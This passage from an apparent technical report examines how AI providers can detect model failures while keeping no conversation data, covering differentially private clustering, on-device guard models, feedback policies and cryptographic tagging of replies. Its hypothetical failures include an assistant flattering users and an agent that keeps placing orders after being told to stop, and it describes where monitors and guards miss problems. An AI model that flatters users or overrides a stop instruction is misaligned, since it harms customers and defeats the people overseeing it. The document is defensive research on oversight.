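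The frequency of releases also affects which failures appear in them. A failure that affects 10 people a day stays below the threshold in every daily release, however many months it continues. In a monthly release, the same failure would total 300 cases, easily enough to be published.

The six-shop chain handles 3,000 exchanges a day. A failure at the same rate would take about nine weeks to affect 19 customers, and with five labels per exchange the wait would be about eleven months. If someone had listed the failure beforehand, a monthly count would show about 9 cases against noise of 1.4. Small deployments therefore gain the most from listing harms in advance.

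Differential privacy does not necessarily hide more rare harms than informal privacy measures do. A minimum cluster size of 25, which Mehta tested on Clio-style summaries, hides slightly more than a differentially private threshold of 19 and provides no formal privacy guarantee.

### Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, built by Google researchers, that finds and describes groups of conversations roughly as Clio does, but with differential privacy throughout.

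1. As in Clio, models summarize each conversation and turn the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centers. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest center, but never publishes the assignments.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
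5. A language model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

The last step uses no extra privacy budget because, once the keywords are private, nothing computed from them can weaken the guarantee. This rule is known as post-processing. Urania's describing model never receives personal details, whereas Clio has to rely on its describing model to leave them out.

The keyword list can also leak private information, so it needs the same protection. Liu and colleagues tried building it from noisy word counts, from a model's suggestions filtered through a threshold, from public conversations, and from a mixture of public and private conversations.

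Since Clio's code isn't public, the team wrote a simplified version without formal privacy and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania recovered. The totals below add up the ε that each part of the pipeline uses, including 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords in clusters | Total ε | Topics recovered |
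|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 150, and it loses more than 90% of the topics. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest.

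The first step down the scale, from a total of 17 to 14, is the most worrying for anyone looking for rare failures, because it removed only 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though their tests couldn't show which. It seems most likely to exclude small and unusual groups.

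Language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both systems scored poorly when a model rated the summaries separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. A pharmacy's list would probably contain "paracetamol" and "dose", but it might have no suitable words for a failure that nobody expected.

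Urania can also describe clusters that don't exist. Some private centers end up far from any real conversation, and noise can raise an empty cluster's size above the threshold. The system then gives the cluster random keywords, and the model writes a description as usual. A safety team might spend a day investigating such a cluster.

Knop and Liu also report an attack that tried to tell whether one sensitive health conversation was among 100 invented ones. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They present this difference as evidence that Urania gives significantly stronger protection. But with only 200 runs, chance alone moves such scores by about 0.04, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two systems, and the mathematical proof is better evidence.

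The proof covers only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work. One pharmacy customer with a rare disease could push the disease's name over a threshold of 19 by asking about it in 30 conversations.

### Newer systems ask narrower questions

Three systems from the autumn of 2026 try to improve on Urania. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops embeddings. A model writes a summary and five keywords for each document, and the system keeps only the keywords above a noisy threshold. In separate calls, the model then proposes topics from these keywords and sorts the documents into them. The process repeats within each topic.

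On six public datasets, at ε of 0.1, 1 and 10, Calliope's descriptions generally fitted their documents better than Urania's, whose quality fell quickly at low ε. However, one Calliope run over more than a million short texts cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

Calliope works well under strict privacy partly because, when no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. That fallback is sensible for studying usage, but it would mislead a provider trying to detect failure D. The provider would receive a list of the subjects one would expect at a pharmacy, with nothing drawn from the month's conversations.

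Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, start with the questions an analyst wants answered. Their system works out which attributes those questions need, sorts every conversation by them, and publishes an artificial table with approximately the same statistics as the real one. At ε = 1 on the public WildChat conversations, a model that saw only SHIP's output answered 63% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 6% when it saw only Urania's. The comparison favors SHIP, because Chen and colleagues designed it to answer questions set in advance, while Urania explores conversations without any.

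SHIP did badly on sequences. When Chen and colleagues asked for the sequence of topics in conversations, the results skewed toward short paths, even at ε = 10, because long sequences are nearly all unique and few reach a threshold. Failure C is also a sequence, and the number of unwanted orders varies by task. The provider would do better to label each task yes or no for whether any order followed a request to stop, and count the labels.

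*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a method that counts concepts from a list fixed before anyone processes the data. A concept such as "assistant praised a decision to stop treatment" therefore means the same thing every month, whereas Urania's and Clio's clusters change with every run. This makes the method suitable for failure B. The method can also protect all of a user's records together by capping what each user contributes.

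Razeghi adds a program that rejects any sentence in the final report that the released numbers don't support. The program is needed because a model can misreport these numbers without breaking privacy, for instance by reversing a comparison. It can't check whether the numbers themselves are right.

### Apple and Google in practice

In 2025, Apple described how it studies the use of its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, while adding noise to the data on each device. For Genmoji, which draws custom emoji from a description, Apple polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular fragment of a prompt has been used on them. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one, with no address or account identifier attached. Apple sets the noise so that "hundreds of people" must use the same term before Apple can discover it. Only people who have agreed to share device analytics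 take part.

Apple uses a different method for whole emails because short fragments don't work for them. It writes a large set of artificial emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends their embeddings to some of the devices. Each device compares them with a few of its user's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal of which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails are most often the closest match and uses them to train or test its models.

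Apple uses these methods to learn what people ask for and improve its features. Its account doesn't mention searching for misbehavior. A provider could adapt the email method to detect failure B by sending out examples of flattering and straightforward replies and learning which kind users' conversations resemble. The method wouldn't work for failure A, because replies with right and wrong doses have almost the same embedding. Even if the embeddings differed, on-device noise would hide 100 cases.

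Google adds the noise centrally, inside trusted execution environments. It uses its system to study Recorder, an app for Pixel phones that transcribes and summarizes speech. Phones whose users have opted in upload encrypted transcripts, a small language model sorts them by topic, and the system releases only noisy totals. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) illustrates the threshold with invented categories, where the system releases "Reminder" and "Business Meeting" but withholds "Alien encounter". Withholding rare categories loses nothing of value for someone studying usage, but a safety team is often looking for them.

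Analysts can change the question they put to the model without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise is added afterwards, whatever the question. This would be useful after a first report of harm, but the software limits how many times each upload can be used and deletes the decryption keys after a set time, so analysts usually have to wait for new data before asking a new question.

Tandon describes the Recorder figures as having an ε of 1 per user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the per-user figure depends on how often a phone uploads. The system is also still fairly small. Tandon gives a limit of around 100,000 inputs per batch, so the pharmacy's daily traffic would need ten batches. The model has only 4 billion parameters, so it can tell a reminder from a business meeting but may not be able to assess a child's dose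 of paracetamol.

Google has used the system to study topics. In its announcement, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, the company also suggests having a second model inside the protected area rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. This comes closest to looking for misbehavior, since a summary that leaves out half a doctor's instructions is a fault in the assistant. Google presents this as something the system can do and reports no faults found that way.

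Google has since run Urania on live traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. The privacy unit was one conversation and the total ε was at most 0.04, so no single conversation could change the probability of any result by more than about 4%. The team dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, which left about 800 clusters.

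This shows that, with enough data, strong privacy requires little loss of accuracy, at least for common behavior. The study was again about usage, and its closest measure of the model's performance was how often people discarded an image and started again with nearly the same prompt. In conversations about social media trends, they did this about twice as often as they asked for a small change. That might mean the images were poor, or that people enjoy seeing another version.

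### Acting on a private count

A published total of "1,090, give or take 1.4" is less precise than it looks, because the 1.4 describes only the noise that the provider deliberately added. Differential privacy does not correct the classifier's mistakes, and a slight drift in the classifier's false-positive rate can move the total by about 100.

The count also does not help anyone reach the 100 people who may be about to take the wrong dose. A message telling the chain's staff that Maria was one of them would depend almost entirely on Maria's data, so no differentially private system could send it reliably. But the guarantee only limits what other people learn about Maria, so the software can show a warning on her own screen, as long as it does so before the server deletes the exchange.

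Engineers who want to repair the fault get no transcript either, but they can get more than one number. If each exchange concerns a single drug, the provider can publish a separate count of flags for each of, say, 500 drugs. One customer's exchange affects only one count, so the whole table uses no more of the privacy budget than a single total, and each count has noise of just 1.4. The classifier's thousand or so false flags would come to about two per drug if spread evenly. If 50 of the day's wrong doses involved methotrexate, an arthritis drug that most patients take once a week and that can kill if taken daily, its count would stand out.

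## Classifiers that run on the user's device

The software that warns Maria about a wrong dose can run on her phone. The phone has the exchange in readable form because it has to display it, and it can keep its copy after the provider's server has deleted the original. When a reply arrives, the pharmacy chain's app passes the question and the reply to a small guard model stored on the phone. The app acts on the model's result, then deletes it or stores it on the phone with the conversation.

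All of this works without a network connection. The provider learns nothing from it unless the app sends something.

### Four uses of a verdict

The app can warn the user, block the reply, add to a private count or offer to send a report.

Warnings can be useful even if the guard makes many mistakes. Suppose it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day, 90 of the 100 customers with a wrong dose would see a message asking them to check it with a pharmacist, and so would about 1,000 customers whose answers were fine. Someone who used the assistant daily would see a false warning about once in three years. If the false-positive rate were 8%, they would see one roughly every 12 days, and most people would soon dismiss the message without reading it.

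Google's Scam Detection for Android analyzes calls and text messages on the phone and warns the user if a conversation resembles a fraud. Its deployment shows that on-device warnings are practical, but it checks what other people say or send, not an assistant's replies. Scams also tend to have recognizable signs, such as urgency and a request for money, whereas an assistant can give a wrong drug dose in an ordinary sentence.

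Blocking protects people who would ignore a warning, but it also hides some harmless replies, and users can't tell which ones because they never see the text. Blocking makes more sense for actions taken by agents, because a payment or an order can be hard to undo.

A private count lets the provider estimate how common a problem is. The noise that each phone adds would make the 100 wrong doses undetectable, but a widespread change such as the flattery would still show.

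The provider sees the text of an exchange only if the customer reports it. If one in ten of the 1,090 customers warned each day agreed to send their exchange, the chain would receive 109 a day. About nine of these would contain real errors, and a pharmacist could read all 109.

### Local assistants and remote ones

If the assistant runs in the cloud, the provider's server can check each reply with a much larger classifier than a phone can run, so a classifier on the device has to offer something else. It can come from a different company than the assistant, which makes the two less likely to share a mistake. It can use facts the customer never sent to the provider, such as a child's weight saved in the app, and it can look back over months of conversations that the server no longer has.

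If the whole assistant runs on the phone, the local guard may be the only separate check on live exchanges. Such assistants need this check because engineers usually fit a model on a phone by storing its weights at lower precision, called quantization, which can weaken its refusals. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) found that three quantized models answered more than 80% of plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak.

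A guard model that runs on a phone has to share the phone's memory with the assistant. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) paired a small Llama model with a guard of about the same size. Adding the guard raised the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 71% to 99%, but roughly doubled memory use and the computation per token. The 99% may be too high, because a larger guard from the same family judged the replies.

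Researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm proposed building the guard's behavior into the assistant. They trained 100 lists of numbers, called soft prompts, that the software places before every request to make the assistant refuse where the guard would have intervened. This method adds less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. It recovered only part of the guard's benefit, and the assistant's score on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 48.5%.

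Another drawback of the design for detecting misbehavior is that it produces no verdict. The assistant just refuses more often, so the app has no flag to count and nothing to prompt it to offer a report.

### Fitting a guard onto a phone

In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) give an early, detailed account of how to shrink a guard model. They started from a 2.8 GB language model, removed a quarter of its layers, narrowed the rest, and stored nearly all the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. They also cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to 20, because a guard needs to output little more than "safe", "unsafe" and some category numbers. Training the small model to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters recovered some of the lost accuracy. The final model took up 440 MB and began its answer within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Android phone.

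LiteLMGuard is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and takes about 135 milliseconds on three phones released between 2021 and 2024. But it checks only prompts, so it would let through a parent's harmless question about paracetamol and miss the wrong dose in the reply. Its reported accuracy of 94% was measured only on harmful prompts, so it is a measure of recall and doesn't show how often the filter would block an ordinary question.

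Checking an agent's actions takes more memory and time. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard that inspects each action an agent proposes in a phone's apps. The guard reads the current screen, up to three earlier steps and a running record of the task. A 4-bit version with 2 billion parameters used 3.67 GiB of memory and took a median of 4.7 seconds per action on a high-end phone chip. Sending the screen to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud took slightly longer, at 5.1 seconds. Even with the guard on the phone, an agent that took 20 actions would spend about a minute and a half waiting for approval.

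Running models also drains the battery. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that 20 conversations with a full on-device assistant used up to a quarter of a phone's charge in under 15 minutes. A guard that outputs one word uses much less power than an assistant that writes a page, although it still has to process the exchange.

*The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14. The phones used about three times as much energy per token as a server that handled many requests together. One model with 4 billion parameters couldn't finish its answers on the iPhone, which was then four years old. A guard designed for this year's best phones may not run on the phones that many pharmacy customers own.

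### Accuracy lost to the smaller size

Several teams have compared small guards with large models on the same tests. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) both give results for guards with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

| Source | Measure | Small guard | Large model |
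|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov and colleagues | F1, English | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| Fedorov and colleagues | False-positive rate, English | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| Fedorov and colleagues | False-positive rate, German | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen Team | F1, English replies | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen Team | F1, prompts in many languages | 74.8 | 85.0 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | Average score across languages | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent violations stopped | 76.2% | 95.5% |
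| Zhang and colleagues | Harmless agent tasks interrupted | 15.7% | 7.6% |

Small guard models now score almost as well as large ones in English. They have also improved quickly: the 0.6-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard scored 83.6, compared with 75.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 2024. The gap between small and large models is often wider in other languages, so a customer who writes in German or Vietnamese may get a less reliable check than one who writes in English.

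The agent figures make the phone's performance look slightly better than it is because they come from two versions of MobileGrail. One version stopped 76.2% of violations, while the 4-bit version that ran in 4.7 seconds stopped 71.4%.

False positives matter most for the pharmacy. At the compressed Llama Guard's false positive rate of 8.4% in English, about 84,000 customers a day would see a needless warning. Even if the classifier caught 90% of wrong doses, only about 1 warning in 900 would be correct. The false positive rate on ordinary pharmacy questions might well be lower, because safety tests tend to include many borderline cases.

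However, none of these tests measured wrong doses. Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, self-harm and copyright violation, but none is designed for accidental errors in medical advice. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is also unlikely to store the right dose of every drug for every age. A program that looks up doses in a pharmacist's reference table would probably do better here too, and on the phone it could also use the child's saved weight.

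### Masking a report before it leaves the phone

A customer may be willing to report a wrong dose but not to send their name with the report. Software on the device can mask such details before the customer sends the report. OpenAI (2026) released a model that does this, Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run. It began as an internal tool that OpenAI (2025) used to mask personal information in training data. OpenAI now promotes it as a way to mask text on the user's own machine.

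Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token, it estimates whether the token begins, continues or ends one of these details, is a complete detail by itself, or is not part of one. A second step chooses the most likely consistent sequence of labels, so that a name can't end before it has begun. Software then replaces the marked text, so "Maria Lopez of 12 Elm Street takes methotrexate daily" becomes "[person] of [address] takes methotrexate daily".

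The model's F1 was 96% on a large synthetic benchmark in six European languages, or 97% after OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. On a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions, its F1 was 54.5%. Part of that drop occurred because the collection defines personal details more narrowly, including only the questioner's. But the model also missed about 20% of the text it should have masked. Further training on a tenth of the collection's training examples raised its F1 to 96%, so the pharmacy chain should adapt the model to its own customers' questions before relying on it.

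Small error rates add up within a report. If each report contains five identifying details and the model catches each detail independently with 98% probability, about one report in ten will still contain at least one of them. If the probability is 80%, two-thirds will. The model's detection rate also depends heavily on context. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number is" came first, and 32% when the number stood alone.

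Even perfect masking would leave the diagnosis, the drug and the symptoms, because Privacy Filter has no category for them. The pharmacist needs these details to judge the reply, but the attack on Clio showed that an age and a few symptoms can be enough to identify someone. Masking can also remove too much. If a parent gives a child's date of birth instead of an age, the filter may hide the fact that determines the dose. OpenAI warns that the tool does not guarantee anonymity and advises keeping human review in medical settings. The app should show the customer the masked text before anything leaves the phone, and let them hide more or restore what the pharmacist needs.

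### The objection to scanning on the device

In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud, and would alert the company if enough of them matched. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, objected to all such systems, which they call client-side scanning. The group included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography.

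Abelson and colleagues mainly argue that a device that inspects private content for one purpose can be made to inspect it for others. A scanner on the device can read material that encryption would otherwise protect, and somebody other than the owner controls the list or model that determines what it searches for. Once the scanner is on everyone's phone, a government can demand an addition to the list, and the owner may never know. Abelson and colleagues therefore reject the claim that scanning on the device is a security feature. Apple dropped its plan for such scanning in 2022.

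A guard that checks an assistant still inspects a person's private conversation, even though its target is a machine with no privacy to lose. A reply about HIV medicines reveals what the user asked, and the guard usually needs to read the question as well.

Who receives the classifier's result matters more. Apple's plan treated the phone's owner as a possible offender and could send evidence to someone else. A warning about a wrong dose goes to the person at risk, who has good reason to want it. If the result stays on the phone, nobody else gains power over the owner.

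Abelson and colleagues could fairly reply that one software update can change where the guard's verdict is sent, since the guard, its labels and its access to private text would already be in place. Some guards also come with labels that a censor would want. Qwen3Guard has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which it defines as demonstrably false information about such things as government actions or historical events, and it checks both users' prompts and the assistant's replies for it. A pharmacy chain that installed this guard to check its assistant would also be installing a political classifier on its customers' phones.

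Blocking raises the same problem even if no data leaves the device, because an app that can block a dangerous dose can also censor an account of a massacre.

A local guard adds more to these dangers when the assistant also runs on the device. A cloud provider can already scan readable text in memory, so a government that wants scanning can order the provider to do it. When the assistant runs wholly on the phone, no outsider reads the conversation, and a guard that can send reports opens a new channel to the outside.

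Design choices can remove some of the danger. The phone's operating system can deny the guard network access, so that a report can leave the phone only through a separate screen that the user controls. The developer can publish the guard and give everyone the same version, which makes it harder to target one person. Outsiders can then test the guard on political texts to see what it flags, although nobody can work out everything it will flag by inspecting its weights. With these protections, the objection seems weak against a warning that the user can ignore or switch off, but it remains strong against any design that reports people automatically.

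### How the four failures fare

For failure A, the wrong doses, a local check can reach people whom a private count can't, but only if it is running. If 70% of customers have the current version of the guard, 10% of those have switched it off, and its recall is 90%, the app would warn roughly 57 of the day's 100 affected customers. Old versions can remain on phones for months because people postpone updates or their phones can't run the new model. The chain could refuse service to anyone without the latest guard, but that would exclude owners of older phones.

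Old versions of the guard also distort any counts that phones send. Suppose the old guard wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless replies and the new one 0.1%. As the share of customers with the new guard grew from 20% to 80%, daily false flags would fall from about 2,600 to 1,400, even if the assistant hadn't changed. The provider would need separate counts for each version and, as on a server, would need to count the checks that ran as well as the flags.

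Warnings are poorly suited to failure B because people enjoy flattery. Telling customers that a reply "may be flattering you" would annoy many of them, and those who most need the warning may be the first to turn it off. Counting flattering replies would be more useful, if a small guard model could recognize flattery consistently enough.

In failure C, the agent runs on a server and can place an order without involving the phone. The phone can intervene only if the ordering system requires the phone's approval for each order. MobileGrail suggests how the phone could then judge an order, because its running record keeps what the user authorized separate from instructions from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested this record on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorized and one not. The guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the full record, and in 7 without the part that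 tracks authorization.

If the guard performed as well at the pharmacy as it did on its benchmark, it would stop about 15 of the day's 20 unwanted continuations, but it would also interrupt nearly 8,000 of the 50,000 daily tasks. The real number of interruptions would probably be lower, since the benchmark's harmless tasks are close copies of its violations. A simpler rule that needs no model should work better. The app can provide a stop button, record when the customer presses it, and ask for confirmation before any later order in that task. The phone can also keep a record of a canceled prescription for the 90 days until the next order is due, which a monitor with a 30-day window can't do.

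A guard with fixed labels won't discover failure D, but it can help after someone else has. Suppose a customer's complaint reveals the failure in March. The provider could train a classifier to detect it and send that classifier to customers' phones, which could search the conversations saved there since January and warn the people affected. No server could do this under zero retention. But the search would look through old private conversations for something someone else chose later, which is the kind of power Abelson and colleagues feared. The app should ask each customer before it searches and show the results only to them.

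## Reports from users and from people outside

A customer who complains that a pharmacy chain's AI assistant stated the wrong dose may have the only copy of the exchange. The chain can investigate only if the customer still has the exchange, either in the app on their phone or in a screenshot, and agrees to send it.

A customer who sends a report consents to storage that zero retention would otherwise rule out. The report screen should show what the app will send, who will read it, how long they will keep it and whether anyone will train a model on it. A customer may be happy for a pharmacist to read one reply but not for an AI company to keep the whole conversation for years. The report may also include someone else's details, as when a parent reports a dose for a child, though the app can mask names before sending it.

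The customer's copy is also temporary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stores transcripts on the user's own machine for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. If the pharmacy's app had the same setting, a customer who took six weeks to connect an illness with the assistant's advice would have no transcript left to send.

Some providers also restrict feedback from organizations with ZDR. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, ZDR accounts cannot opt in to the company's data-sharing mechanisms, which include a thumbs-down button in its testing interface. Anthropic asks some Claude Code users who have rated a session whether it may view the transcript, but never asks this of users in ZDR organizations.

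These restrictions are sensible, because they stop an employee from sending a hospital's records to an AI company with one click. But they also remove the easiest way to report a fault in the model. The pharmacy chain would have to build its own report button, send the reports to its own pharmacists and let them decide what to pass on to the provider.

### What a thumbs-down sends

People who press a feedback button often send much more than the reply they are complaining about. When someone rates a reply in Anthropic's commercial chat products, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. It removes the link to the user's and customer's identities before using the feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that giving feedback allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even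 if the user has opted out of training.

Google ordinarily keeps Gemini app chats for 72 hours if the user has turned off the "Keep Activity" setting. If that user submits feedback, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. Someone who complains about a recipe in the evening may therefore also send Google a question they asked about a rash that morning.

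Microsoft collects feedback on Copilot, the assistant in its office software, in stages. Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down sends only that rating. If the user then presses "Submit", Microsoft receives the prompt and the reply. It asks separately for the chat history, related files and logs, and lets the user preview them where possible.

| Product | What the feedback includes | How long the provider keeps it |
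|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans (OpenAI) | The entire conversation, which OpenAI may use for training | No period given |
| API testing interface (OpenAI) | The conversation so far, with files; off by default | No period given |
| Commercial chat products (Anthropic) | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years |
| Claude Code, feedback command (Anthropic) | The full conversation history, including code | 5 years |
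| Claude Code, transcript request after a rating (Anthropic) | The transcript and session log | Up to 6 months |
| Gemini app with "Keep Activity" off (Google) | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads | Up to 3 years |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft) | Prompt and reply; more if the user agrees | No period given |

Microsoft's approach would suit the pharmacy best. One prompt and one reply are usually enough to judge a complaint about a wrong dose, but a complaint about an agent that kept placing orders requires the task history. The app can ask for that history only when the complaint is about an agent.

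A report can also leave out the text altogether. jacobcamp (2026) explains in *Strengthening Microsoft 365 and Copilot in Government Clouds with In-Product User Feedback* that users of Microsoft's cloud services for the US government can by default send only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a category from a fixed list, unless administrators turn on written comments. This default protects confidential material, but a pharmacist can't learn from a thumbs-down which drug was involved. A text box would also let a customer describe failure D, which no fixed list covers.

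Other reporting tools depend on the provider still having the conversation. The form described in Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* requires the web address of the content, and a deleted exchange has no address. Microsoft lets administrators attach up to 30 past conversations to their feedback, but only if the organization has kept them.

### How Facebook checks a report

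Screenshots are easy to forge. Someone who wanted compensation from the pharmacy chain could change "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a minute, and without a log, the provider couldn't prove that its model had written "5 mg".

Encrypted messaging services have the same problem. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) says the company can't see what people send unless someone chooses to report a message. Meta then has to know whether the reported message is genuine. Facebook's solution, called message franking, works roughly as follows when Bob sends Alice a message.

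1. Bob's app creates a fresh random key and uses it to compute a fingerprint of the message. Anyone who has the message and the key can recompute the fingerprint, but the fingerprint alone reveals nothing about the message.
2. The app encrypts the message and the key so that only Alice can read them. It sends the encrypted package and the fingerprint to Facebook.
3. Facebook can't read the message, but it signs the fingerprint and forwards everything to Alice.
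4. Alice's app decrypts the package and checks that the fingerprint matches the message.
5. If Alice reports the message, her app sends Facebook the message, the key, the fingerprint and the signature. Facebook checks its own signature and recomputes the fingerprint.

Facebook doesn't need to store the message or the fingerprint. The scheme has to stop Alice from reporting a message that Bob never sent, and stop Bob from sending a message that Alice can read but can't report. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart were the first to formalize the idea, in 2017.

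The second kind of cheating was possible with images. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues broke the faster method that Facebook used for attachments in *Fast Message Franking* (2019). According to the survey *SoK* (2022), a sender could exploit the way Facebook removed duplicate attachments, so that when the recipient reported an abusive image, Facebook received only a harmless one.

### Tagging an assistant's replies

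The franking papers are about messages between people. The version below is an original adaptation for the pharmacy's assistant. It is simpler because the provider can read the exchange while answering it.

1. When the model has finished its reply, the server joins together the prompt, the reply, the time, the model version and a random number that it uses only once.
2. It computes a tag from them with a secret key K:

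   tag = HMAC(K, prompt ‖ reply ‖ time ‖ version ‖ random number)

The provider's server makes a fingerprint, or tag, of each prompt and reply using HMAC, a standard function for this purpose. It sends the tag to the app with the reply, along with the time, version and random number used to make the tag, then deletes the text. The app stores these values with the conversation. If the customer reports the reply, the app sends the text and the values to the provider, which recomputes the tag. If it matches, the provider's server produced exactly this reply to exactly this prompt. If anyone has changed "5 mg" to "50 mg" in the text, the tag won't match.

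The provider must keep K for as long as it wants to accept reports, but it stores nothing about individual exchanges. The random number also lets the provider detect when someone submits the same genuine exchange repeatedly.

The tag has to cover the prompt because the same reply can be right for an adult and dangerous for a child. It also has to cover any instructions the chain's software added to the prompt. Customers never see these instructions, so the app could store a fingerprint of them and the chain could supply the wording later.

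If a customer masked a name before sending the report, the text would change and no longer match its tag. The server can avoid this by splitting the text into short pieces, computing a fingerprint for each piece with its own random number, and making the tag from the list of fingerprints. The customer then sends the readable pieces with their random numbers, but only the fingerprints of the hidden pieces. If the fingerprints were computed without random numbers, anyone could uncover a hidden name by trying common names until a fingerprint matched.

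Facebook judges disputes between users of its messaging service, but an AI provider would be judging complaints about its own product. Only someone who has the secret key K can check an HMAC tag, so the provider could reject a genuine report and the customer would have no way to prove that the report was genuine.

A digital signature removes this problem, because anyone can check it with the provider's public key, including a regulator or a journalist. But anyone who steals the conversation can also prove that it is genuine. *SoK* describes deniability, the ability to deny having sent a message, as a fundamental goal of Facebook's scheme. A customer who has asked about HIV medicines might well want that ability. The provider could instead use HMAC and give K to an independent auditor, who could check disputed reports without letting everyone else verify every conversation.

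### Signed replies in practice

Developers have been asking for signed replies for some time. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) proposed a download button that would produce a signed file recording the prompt, the model and whether a safeguard had changed the reply. That design kept a copy on the server, which zero data retention would not allow. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for either a link to verify a stored response or a signature returned with the response. Only the signature would work under zero data retention.

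The most detailed design, *AEX* (Guan, 2026), is a proposed extension to providers' existing interfaces. It adds a signed field to each response that ties the response to its request. When the model sends its reply in small chunks, *AEX* combines each chunk's fingerprint with the earlier ones, so the app can detect if someone has removed, reordered or cut off part of the reply.

AEX also allows for companies between the user and the model. If the pharmacy chain's server rewrites a customer's question before passing it on, or edits the reply, it can add a signed receipt for the change. The receipt would help settle whether the model wrote "50 mg" or the chain's software introduced the error.

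The cloud company Phala already offers signed receipts for exchanges that pass through its protected hardware, as its *Verify signature* describes, and the proposed internet standard *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) defines a common format. Guan points out that a signature doesn't show that the reply is true, that no hidden prompt influenced it, or which model weights produced it. A signature from a dishonest signer shows only that the signer signed the receipt.

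### Proving the order of events

A customer could ask the assistant to play a careless pharmacist in a comedy sketch, then report only the last reply, and the reply's tag would still be valid. A single reply also can't prove failure C, where the agent keeps ordering after the customer has told it to stop, because the complaint depends on whether the order or the instruction to stop came first.

*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) extended franking to whole conversations. In a conversation between two people, the platform counts how many messages each person has sent and how many each has received. Whenever someone sends or receives a message, the platform issues a tag that includes the current counts. A moderator can then work out the order of the reported messages and see how many the reporter has left out.

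Counting received messages matters because the customer and the agent can see the same conversation in different orders. Suppose the customer's phone sent "stop" at 10:02, the agent placed an order at 10:03, and a bad connection delayed the customer's message until 10:04. The agent did nothing wrong, but timestamps from the phone and the order system would suggest that it ignored the instruction. The count of messages it had received would show that the instruction hadn't arrived when it placed the order.

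The counters contain no text, but a provider still has to store them for each conversation. Namavari and Ristenpart also describe a version in which users' devices store this information, which fits zero retention better. The pharmacy's agent can place orders while the customer's phone is off, so it would need one more change. The provider could attach a tag to each order, and the chain's order system would store it.

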